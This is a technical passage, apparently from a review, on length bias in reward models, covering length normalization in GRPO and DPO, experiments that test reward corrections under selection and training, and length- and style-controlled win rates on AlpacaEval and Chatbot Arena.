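*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that responses get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. In the four-answer example, average length falls whatever the initial share of right answers, so the lengthening at low accuracy probably comes from a network's updates spreading to similar responses. The paper also argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because encouragement and discouragement roughly balance within each step, and that it should be stronger in GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio for the whole response and discards many more tokens through clipping.

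Measurements fit this account but don't isolate the cause. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that wrong responses became much longer than right ones during GRPO training of a small Qwen model. Harder problems also lead to longer attempts and more mistakes, so some gap would appear under any algorithm.

Dividing by length can make training reduce the reward it is supposed to increase. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an exact example with three possible outcomes for one request.

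| Outcome | Length | Reward | Probability | Change per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0 | 10% | +0.0003 |
| Short success | 1 | 1 | 10% | +0.0014 |
| Long success | 100 | 1 | 80% | −0.0017 |

The short success gets a hundred times the weight of the long one. The update makes the short success more likely mostly by making the long one less likely, and some of the probability the long one loses goes to failure. Without the division by length, a small step would make failure less likely.

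The example is extreme, because with these probabilities the expected update reduces the success rate only if the short success is more than about 33 times shorter than the long one. Schwab also proves that the reversal requires lengths to vary among the successes or among the failures. A difference in average length between the two groups isn't enough. If training can change the probability of each outcome freely, and step size is measured by how much the distribution changes, the update never reduces the success rate to first order. A language model's probabilities can't be changed this freely, because all its responses share the same parameters. The loss can also be temporary. In one of Schwab's simulations, training with length normalization lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook training without it.

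Instead of dividing by response length, DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same weight. Dr. GRPO drops the division by response length, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that it also drops the division by the standard deviation of rewards and the KL term. Comparing standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO therefore tests three changes at once. To measure how much length drift comes from the optimizer, a designer can train twice on the same corrected reward and change only the division by length.

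Refitting the length correction is a poor remedy for this part of the drift, because the new correction would reward length to cancel the optimizer's pressure toward short answers, or penalize length to cancel pressure toward long ones. The refitted reward would then be biased under any algorithm without that pressure, including best-of-N selection.

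## Tests of corrected rewards under selection and training

The formulas for optimal policies show what optimization can do to a corrected reward, but experiments are needed to find out what it does in practice. Few researchers have tested whether a correction that works on the reference data still works on the responses that selection or training produces. Testing this with best-of-N selection takes the least compute because it needs no training run.

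### Two corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The local regression of Huang and colleagues subtracts a fitted curve from the score, and the probe of Fein and colleagues removes a direction from the hidden state. The test used the samples described earlier, 64 responses by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues fitted both corrections on some of the prompts and tested them on 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 math problems from GSM8K that were not used for fitting. For each prompt, they then selected the response that each reward model scored highest, with and without each correction.

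The regression reduced the average absolute pooled correlation across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The probe reduced this within-prompt figure to 0.035. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that an AI judge preferred the responses picked with the correction to those picked without it, after adjusting for length.

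| Reward model (AlpacaEval) | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After regression | After probe | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
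| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The rise from 0.103 to 0.116 looks small because these are averages of absolute correlations, which ignore sign. The regression lowered the correlation between score and length for every model, by 0.04 to 0.32. The signed average went from +0.08 to −0.10, so a mild preference for longer responses became a slightly stronger preference for shorter ones. If scores and lengths had a joint normal distribution, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B would pick responses about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the average for their prompt before the regression, and about 0.5 standard deviations shorter after it.

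On math problems the regression erred in the other direction.

| Reward model (GSM8K) | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After regression | After probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, regression | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
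| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Pooling probably explains both errors, as in the earlier example with prompts A and B. Instructions that call for long answers may get higher scores on average, so the regression subtracts too much for length. Hard math problems tend to get long attempts and low scores, so the regression adds a bonus for length on those problems.

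Lamparth and colleagues present the re-test as evidence of a gap between the data used to measure a bias and the data that optimization acts on. It is fair evidence of a gap caused by pooling. But the same model wrote the fitting and test responses, to the same kinds of prompts, so the re-test can't show what happens when a policy starts to write differently. They also didn't try a curve fitted within prompts, which might have passed. The comparison doesn't show that probes are better than regressions either, because they built the probe from long and short responses to the same prompt but fitted the regression on pooled data.

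Lamparth and Fein co-authored both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's. They left the regression at its default strength. Fein and colleagues report results that appear to come from the same experiment, so those results don't count as a replication. For the AlpacaEval test, they built a new probe from AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing the one from math problems.

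A smaller correlation also doesn't guarantee better responses. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the probe brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval almost to zero, yet the win rate was 46.2%, the lowest in the table. This model had slightly preferred shorter responses, and that preference may have been useful. The probe may also have removed something besides length, but nobody measured other features of the selected responses. On GSM8K, the probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa, the model with by far the largest length bias. For the four newer models, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

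### A length penalty under GRPO

Selection can only choose among responses the starting policy already writes. To test training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the score and trained for 600 steps with four random seeds at each setting.

They measured response length on general instructions and tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They also asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it give each answer with a probability that the answer was right. The last row of the table shows the chance that a random right answer had a higher stated probability than a random wrong one. Parentheses contain 95% confidence intervals.

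| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Right answer has higher confidence | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |

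Lamparth and colleagues classify the strongest penalty as harmful bias substitution. The evidence of harm is good, because training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at 56%, so the penalty caused the drop. A designer who checked only MMLU would have missed it. The size of the drop is much less certain, since the interval runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per policy, most of that width must come from differences between seeds.

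The evidence of substitution is weaker. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Accuracy could fall without a matching drop in confidence even if training never rewarded confidence.

The proposed mechanism is plausible. Hedging takes words, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty further encourages a policy to drop hedges. But the researchers didn't check whether reward rose with stated confidence among the trained policies' responses, though they suggest a within-prompt regression that would test this. They also didn't count refusals, which could have lowered accuracy. They tested sycophancy by measuring how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and found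 no significant change.

This penalty was also a fixed amount, chosen without estimating how much the reward depended on length. Training without it added only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens during training. Undoing that growth would take a penalty close to 4, which gave a mean length of 188 tokens and no clearly significant change in accuracy or confidence. A penalty of 8 made responses much shorter than the untrained model's. It is also large compared with typical score differences, such as the gap of about 11 points between chosen and rejected responses for Skywork-Qwen-8B, a related reward model.

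The harm at a coefficient of 8 may therefore come from an excessive penalty, which a smaller coefficient would fix. However, at 4, estimated accuracy also fell by four points and estimated confidence rose by two, and four seeds are too few to rule out a real effect of that size. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, provide some similar evidence from other models. They trained three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a fixed length penalty, and the policies' win rates still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attributed the decline to overly cautious refusals and showed examples, but did not compare the number of refusals with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

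### Length and the implicit reward in DPO

In an earlier study, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) directly examined how the link between reward and length changes from preference data to policy samples. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards. Their preference data favored length only slightly, with chosen responses averaging 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in a dialogue dataset, and 38 and 35 in a dataset of summaries. Yet the trained policies wrote responses about twice as long.

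DPO's implicit reward, β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], had little or no correlation with length on the preference data. On responses sampled from the trained policies, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance, which corresponds to correlations of 0.55 to 0.68.

This looks like a length bias that was invisible on the reference data, but the implicit reward can show the same pattern without any preference for length. Suppose that at every position the starting policy chooses equally between two synonyms, and the trained policy chooses the first one 75% of the time. Training doesn't change the chance of stopping, so the distribution of lengths stays the same. The average contribution of each token to log(π/π₀) depends on which policy wrote the response:

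trained policy: 0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = +0.131

starting policy: 0.5 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.5 · log(0.25/0.5) = −0.144

With β = 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 1.3 points per hundred tokens among the trained policy's responses and falls by 1.4 among the starting policy's. This reward is summed over the tokens in a response, so length predicts the total even though training changed only the choice of words. The doubling of response length is therefore better evidence of bias in these experiments than the share of reward variance that length explains.

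Park and colleagues also tested a correction. They changed the DPO loss for each pair of a chosen response c and a rejected response d to

−log σ(β log[π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)] − β log[π(d | x)/π₀(d | x)] + α(|c| − |d|))

where |c| and |d| are lengths in tokens. If the chosen response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. If the chosen response is shorter, the policy learns more. At the optimum, this has the same effect as subtracting α points per token from the reward.

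The penalized policies wrote responses much closer in length to those of the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19–37% of the variance in the implicit reward on policy samples in 11 of the 12 penalized settings. As the synonym example shows, some of this would be expected even from a policy with no length bias, so these percentages don't measure how much bias remained after the penalty.

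The penalty's effect on quality depends on which unpenalized policy is used for comparison. Park and colleagues compared penalized policies with unpenalized ones that had a larger β and wrote responses of about the same length. GPT-4 gave the penalized policies higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. At the same β, the differences were smaller, and Park and colleagues did not consider them statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues disagree about one setting, summaries with β = 0.05, where they estimate that the penalty significantly lowered the win rate, from about 56% to 45%. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, which could explain some of that drop. Each setting also had only one training run.

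In dialogue training without the penalty, responses almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher, with responses about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that the unpenalized policy learned length first and then failed to learn subtler signs of quality.

### Four strengths of correction in mathematical training

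*Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how much to correct a reward. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO. The reward is the score from a frozen value network that had learned to predict whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct.

The average score fell with length, from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop was justified, because the share of correct solutions also fell, from 92% to 14%. Subtracting the average score at each length would have removed the justified part of the drop too.

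The researchers therefore calculated the correction separately for correct and incorrect solutions:

1. Sort the solutions into ten groups by length.
2. In each group, find how far the average score of the correct solutions lies from the average for all correct solutions.
3. Do the same for the incorrect solutions.
4. Average the two differences and subtract the result from every score in the group.

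Suppose correct solutions average 0.8 overall but 0.7 when they are long, and incorrect ones average 0.3 overall but 0.2 when they are long. The offset for long solutions is −0.1, so the correction adds 0.1 to their scores. Long correct solutions now average 0.8 and long incorrect ones 0.3. If most long solutions are wrong, long solutions still score lower on average, as they should. The method requires knowing which solutions are correct. A program can check correctness for these math problems but not for most requests to a chatbot.

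The main comparison was between the full correction curve, two versions that stopped changing beyond a certain length, and no correction. The researchers defined a correction's strength as its spread across solutions to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the initial policy scored 21.2%.

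| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in length | Solutions cut off at the limit | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% (full curve) | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Although the full curve was carefully estimated on 12,046 solutions, training on it caused a strong drift toward longer solutions. Interpolating between the middle rows suggests that a strength of about 20% would have kept length steady, but this is only a rough guide because the runs stopped at different points.

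*Unlocking the Critic* gives one possible reason for the drift. A similar version of the curve, fitted on fewer solutions, left a correlation between score and length of −0.26 among correct solutions and +0.22 among incorrect ones. Their average was close to zero, but a policy could still raise the reward for its wrong answers by making them longer. The researchers also pooled problems when calculating the offsets, which may have contributed to the drift because hard problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores even when the outcome is the same.

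Early accuracy tests can be misleading. At step 110, the full correction reached 29.2%, the best result of any run in the paper and above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on verified answers, but it finished with the worst result of the four. Part of the peak was luck, since it is the highest of many noisy measurements, and the researchers' adjustment for this lowers it to 25.7%. The 16% correction kept length nearly constant and was the only one to finish above the initial policy. But its gain of 0.9 points amounts to about two more correct attempts out of 240 (eight at each of 30 problems), so steady length prevented a collapse without clearly improving the policy.

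During the decline under the full correction, the average number of times a response stated its answer rose from 1.8 at the start to 68 by step 250, when 91% of responses never finished their reasoning. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). This pattern resembles bias substitution, although restating an answer also makes a response longer. Under the 16% correction, restatements rose only from 1.9 to 2.6.

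A yes-or-no reward did stabilize training. The researchers subtracted the length offsets, then gave a reward of 1 to solutions whose corrected score exceeded 0.52 and 0 to the rest. Scoring further above the threshold earned nothing extra, so the policy had much less to gain from changing length. In three runs of more than 300 steps, length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Final accuracy was 20.0–23.8%, compared with 21.7% for the policy trained on verified answers. With the threshold but without the offsets, responses became 20% shorter within 100 steps.

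All the runs were on mathematics with one model, and every setting except the yes-or-no reward was run only once. The researchers used no KL penalty, so the objective did not discourage the policies from moving away from their starting point. A typical RLHF run includes this penalty and might drift less.

### Thirty papers without a complete test

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. To show that a correction was a clean success, a paper would need to measure true reward and off-target features on the responses of policies optimized with and without the correction. None of the 30 reported all of these measurements.

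For five of the 30 papers, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 re-test. Another twelve report better policies but not the full set of off-target features. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. A few papers tracked length, and one also tracked refusals of harmless requests, but none measured the confidence of the optimized policy's answers.

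These counts don't show that corrections usually fail, because a paper is in the first group if even one setting goes wrong. Huang and colleagues' correction improved the policy in all four of their DPO comparisons, and its two significant losses in the re-test had win rates less than two points below 50%. The improvements in the other twelve papers are also evidence that corrections often help, at least according to the judges and benchmarks used. No list of off-target features is complete, so a strict enough reader could refuse to accept any correction.

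The missing measurements limit what a higher win rate can show. If an AI judge prefers confident answers, a correction that makes the policy more confident may raise its win rate even when accuracy falls. The published results would look much the same whether such shifts were rare or common, so they can't be used to estimate how often bias substitution happens. It is also unknown how large the shifts are and whether they matter to users.

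A more informative experiment would fit a length correction by comparing responses to the same prompt, sampled from the starting policy. It would then train policies with and without the correction, with rewards on the same scale, and compare the length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and quality of their responses. The GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is close to this design, but it would need a fitted correction instead of a fixed penalty, more seeds and a direct measure of response quality.

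## Measuring the finished policy with length and style controls

Much of the evidence that reward corrections improve policies consists of length-controlled win rates, which are themselves corrected. An evaluator estimates how a judge's choices vary with length and removes that effect. Many of the problems with correcting a reward therefore recur, although the evaluator has the advantage that the policy is fixed.

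### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues fit them with a logistic model:

P(policy's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

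Here θ is the policy's overall advantage over the baseline. The length difference d is the policy's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge favors extra length. Because tanh levels off, increasing the length difference from two to three standard deviations hardly changes the prediction. The last term contains the instruction's difficulty, γ, and the policy's sensitivity to it, ψ.

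The length-controlled win rate sets d to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a policy answers "Why does bread rise?" in 200 words, the baseline uses 40, and s is 160 words. If θ = −0.4, φ = 1 and the instruction term is 0.1, the model predicts a win with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76 + 0.1) = 61%. Setting d to zero removes the length term and lowers the prediction to σ(−0.3) = 43%.

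Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the other coefficients separately for each policy, so a new entry doesn't change existing scores. To test the method, they asked several models for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, raw | Standard, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
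|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The control removes most of the gain from asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail, but less of the gain for the weaker models. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its controlled win rate by five points, enough to match the rate for GPT-4's standard answers.

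The control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. With a p-value of 0.07, the improvement could be due to chance. Arena's voters may favor long answers too, so closer agreement with them suggests the AI judge's length bias was larger than theirs, but it doesn't show that the control removed all of that bias.

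Someone can deliberately exploit the regression to raise a model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the predicted rate to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models.

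A policy can cause a similar problem without any such manipulation. If nearly all its answers are two or more standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh(d/s) is almost always close to 1, and the length term is hard to separate from θ. The estimate then depends on the few instructions where the two answers are similar in length. Each policy also gives only one answer per instruction, so φ is estimated from comparisons across instructions, like the slope in a pooled reward correction. If a policy writes longer answers on subjects where it performs better, φ will include some of the effect of that better performance.

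### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c · z)

The vector z contains four differences between the two answers: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two answers' values and then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020 = 0.02).

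The fitted coefficient for length was 0.249, so a one-unit increase in the normalized feature raised the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists tend to be longer. The table shows how some overall ranks changed.

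| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS had introduced the method partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. With the controls applied, GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude rose, as expected. But the analysis is observational. As LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient may include some real quality.

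Arena now treats style effects as specific to the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to the formula without style control by default, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, where voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Other leaderboards use the same approach. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

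Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena fits one set of style coefficients for all models, so a model's score depends on which others compete. Suppose one unit of extra length adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning in half of the battles, where extra words are mostly padding, and 0.4 in the other half, where they add content. If lengths vary equally in both halves, the fitted coefficient is about 0.25. If new models raise the share of battles with useful extra words to 80%, the coefficient rises to about 0.34. A model whose answers are one unit longer than its opponents' then loses another 0.09 in log-odds, or about 16 Elo points, although its answers and the votes on them haven't changed.

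### Refitting on each policy's own responses

An evaluator can fit the length term on the finished policy's responses, whereas a designer has to fit a reward correction before training, without knowing whether it will still work on the responses that training produces.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, needed both kinds of correction. Their training method, QRPO, uses the rank of a response's reward among those of samples from the starting policy. The reward came from ArmoRM, whose developers had already reduced its length bias on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Matrenok and colleagues observed that the bias persisted on responses that differed from that dataset, though they don't say how much of it remained. A correction fitted on reference data risks this kind of failure.

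They therefore also reported a length-controlled reward, with a slope fitted separately for each trained policy:

1. For each prompt, sample responses from the starting policy and calculate the mean and standard deviation of their rewards and lengths.
2. Express the trained policy's reward and length on that prompt as numbers of standard deviations from those means.
3. Fit one line across all prompts, reward ≈ k · length + b.
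4. Subtract k · length and convert the result back to the original reward scale.

Suppose the starting policy's answers to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. A 450-token answer is 1.5 standard deviations above the average length, so if k = 0.3, it loses 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.009 points. The reduced reward estimates what the answer would have received at the starting policy's average length.

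Controlling for length can reverse a comparison between two policies. With Llama 8B on UltraFeedback prompts, the QRPO policy had a lower reward than a policy trained with SimPO, a length-normalized variant of DPO (0.1504 against 0.1539), but a higher reward after length control (0.1556 against 0.1535). On AlpacaEval, however, length control lowered the QRPO policy's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%.

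The likely explanation is that the QRPO policy wrote long answers, which GPT-4 favored and ArmoRM scored lower. Each control would then have canceled its judge's length preference, lowering the policy's AlpacaEval score and raising its reward. If the long answers deserved their lower reward, the length-controlled reward is too high. Fitting the slope on the right responses doesn't show whether the length effect is bias.

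Refitting also makes the remaining linear dependence of reward on length zero by construction, at least in standardized units, so a flat line afterward is not evidence that an earlier correction survived training. The slope k that the evaluator subtracts is more informative because it measures how strongly reward still varied with length among the policy's responses.

### Changing the instructed length still changes the score

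Setting the length term to zero predicts results for answers the policy didn't write, even when the evaluator fits that term on the policy's own answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) leaves open whether models can still game the resulting score.

In the earlier experiment, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges, and its controlled win rate still varied from 36.2% to 54.3%.

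| Average words | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The rise from 43.8% to 54.3% may be justified, since longer answers can contain more useful information. The fall at 913 words is harder to accept. The win rate dropped by only 4 points before the length control but by 18 after it. The baseline's answers averaged 364 words, so few were close to 913, and the prediction at equal length probably depends on very little data.

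Hu and colleagues propose matching answers by length instead of modeling length's effect. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. It compares each policy answer with a reference answer from the same band. The table shows how GPT-4's answers under three different instructions compare with its own reference answers.

| Instruction | Human win rate, original lengths | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Human win rate, matched lengths | AdapAlpaca |
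|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rates with human choices at the original lengths and find gaps of up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair, because the controlled rate is supposed to predict choices at equal length. The gaps from human choices at matched lengths are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. AdapAlpaca is still closer in every row, but it has an advantage because its judge and the human evaluators compared the same answers.

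Length matching also reduces the measured gain from training. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO, which made their answers 39–45% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. In log-odds, which allow a fairer comparison when win rates are this low, matching removes a third to a half of the gain.

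Matching answers by length has its own problems. GPT-4's short reference answers are much weaker than its standard ones, so a policy that writes less is compared with weaker answers. Asking a model to fit a length band can also change the content of its answers, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts don't determine a right length. A question about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. The benchmark therefore adds a word limit to each prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Answers over the limit lose automatically, and an AI judge compares the rest with that shortest answer. One version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B broke it 10% of the time and won 39%. The stated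 limit avoids the need to guess what length the user wanted, but the score depends on both answer quality and the ability to count words.

### Useful length and answers that are too short

The earlier objection to removing a mediator also applies to the length-controlled win rate. If training teaches a policy to add the feeding schedule to its sourdough answer, the addition may raise that score only slightly.

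The opposite error, overrating answers that are too short, matters more for judging reward corrections. GPT-4's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, although human evaluators seldom preferred them. A length penalty that is too strong could produce a policy with similarly thin answers, and a designer who looked only at the controlled rate might miss the problem because length control would hide much of the loss in quality. The raw win rate would reveal it only if the judge's own length bias were small, so human readers need to compare the answers at the lengths users will see.

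### When developers select on the controlled score

Developers also use controlled scores to choose between training methods. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested the components of many DPO variants and combined those that helped. For example, they kept DPO's standard loss because it did better on AlpacaEval than an alternative. The final method raised Llama-3-8B's controlled win rate on the same benchmark from 22.9% to 51.7%.

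Part of such a gain can be luck. If 20 policies are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the one that scores highest will look, on average, about 2.8 points better than it is. Matrenok and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts, with the help of their length-controlled reward, and reporting results on another.

Arena makes a similar argument in response to criticism that companies test many models privately before release. It estimates that this testing gives an advantage of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the advantage to disappear as new votes arrive. AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of 805 instructions, so an advantage gained by luck on them doesn't fade with new data.

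New votes don't help if developers have trained a model to have features that voters like but the controls leave out. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive, and they added emoji and sentiment to the controls. Arena cautions that positive sentiment may go along with better answers, which is the same difficulty as with length.

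### What a controlled win rate says about a reward correction

To test a reward correction, a designer can train one policy on the corrected reward and another on the original, then compare their controlled win rates. If the corrected policy's rate is clearly higher, the judge probably found its answers better for reasons other than length. The logistic model can also predict the win rate between the two policies, because Dubois and colleagues designed it so that coefficients fitted against one baseline can be used to compare any two models.

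But the controlled win rate doesn't measure whether the corrected reward still depends on length, because the coefficient φ describes the judge, not the reward model. If the correction failed completely on the trained policy's responses, there could be a strong incentive for padding, but the controlled win rate might hardly change because it adjusts for length. Comparing the average response length before and after training would be a better way to detect this failure.

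A larger gap is that the controls don't cover off-target features. Suppose a length correction makes a policy sound more confident without making it more accurate, and the judge's preference for confidence adds 0.2 to the policy's log-odds of winning each comparison. Its controlled win rate against an otherwise equal policy would then be 55% instead of 50%. Because the regression has no term for confidence, its estimate of the policy's overall advantage, θ, would include this preference.

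Adding a confidence term could remove this bonus from the score, but the score still wouldn't show that confidence had risen. In the GRPO experiment described earlier, the strongest length penalty made answers to trivia questions less accurate but more confident. A comparison on general instructions could easily miss that change, so the evaluator has to measure accuracy, confidence and other off-target features and report them next to the win rate.

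## Checking and refitting the correction as the policy moves

Whoever approves a corrected reward can test it before training, monitor it during training, and compare the finished policies before release. Tests done before training take the least effort but miss the most problems.

### Forecasting the drift from existing samples

The formula for the optimal policy gives a forecast without any training. The designer samples responses to each prompt from the starting policy, weights each one by w = exp(r′/β), where r′ is the corrected reward, and takes weighted averages. For length z, the forecast for one prompt is

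Σ wᵢ zᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose five answers to the bread prompt have 40, 60, 80, 200 and 400 words and corrected scores of 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5. They average 156 words. The forecast is 197 words for β = 2 and 337 words for β = 0.5. In the second case, the 400-word answer has 78% of the total weight, so the forecast depends mostly on one response. The effective sample size measures this:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

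The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. Here it is 4.5 for β = 2 and 1.6 for β = 0.5.

If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a large sample keeps a fraction exp(−(s/β)²) of its size.

| s/β | Fraction of the sample that counts | Samples per prompt for an effective size of 20 |
|---|---|---|
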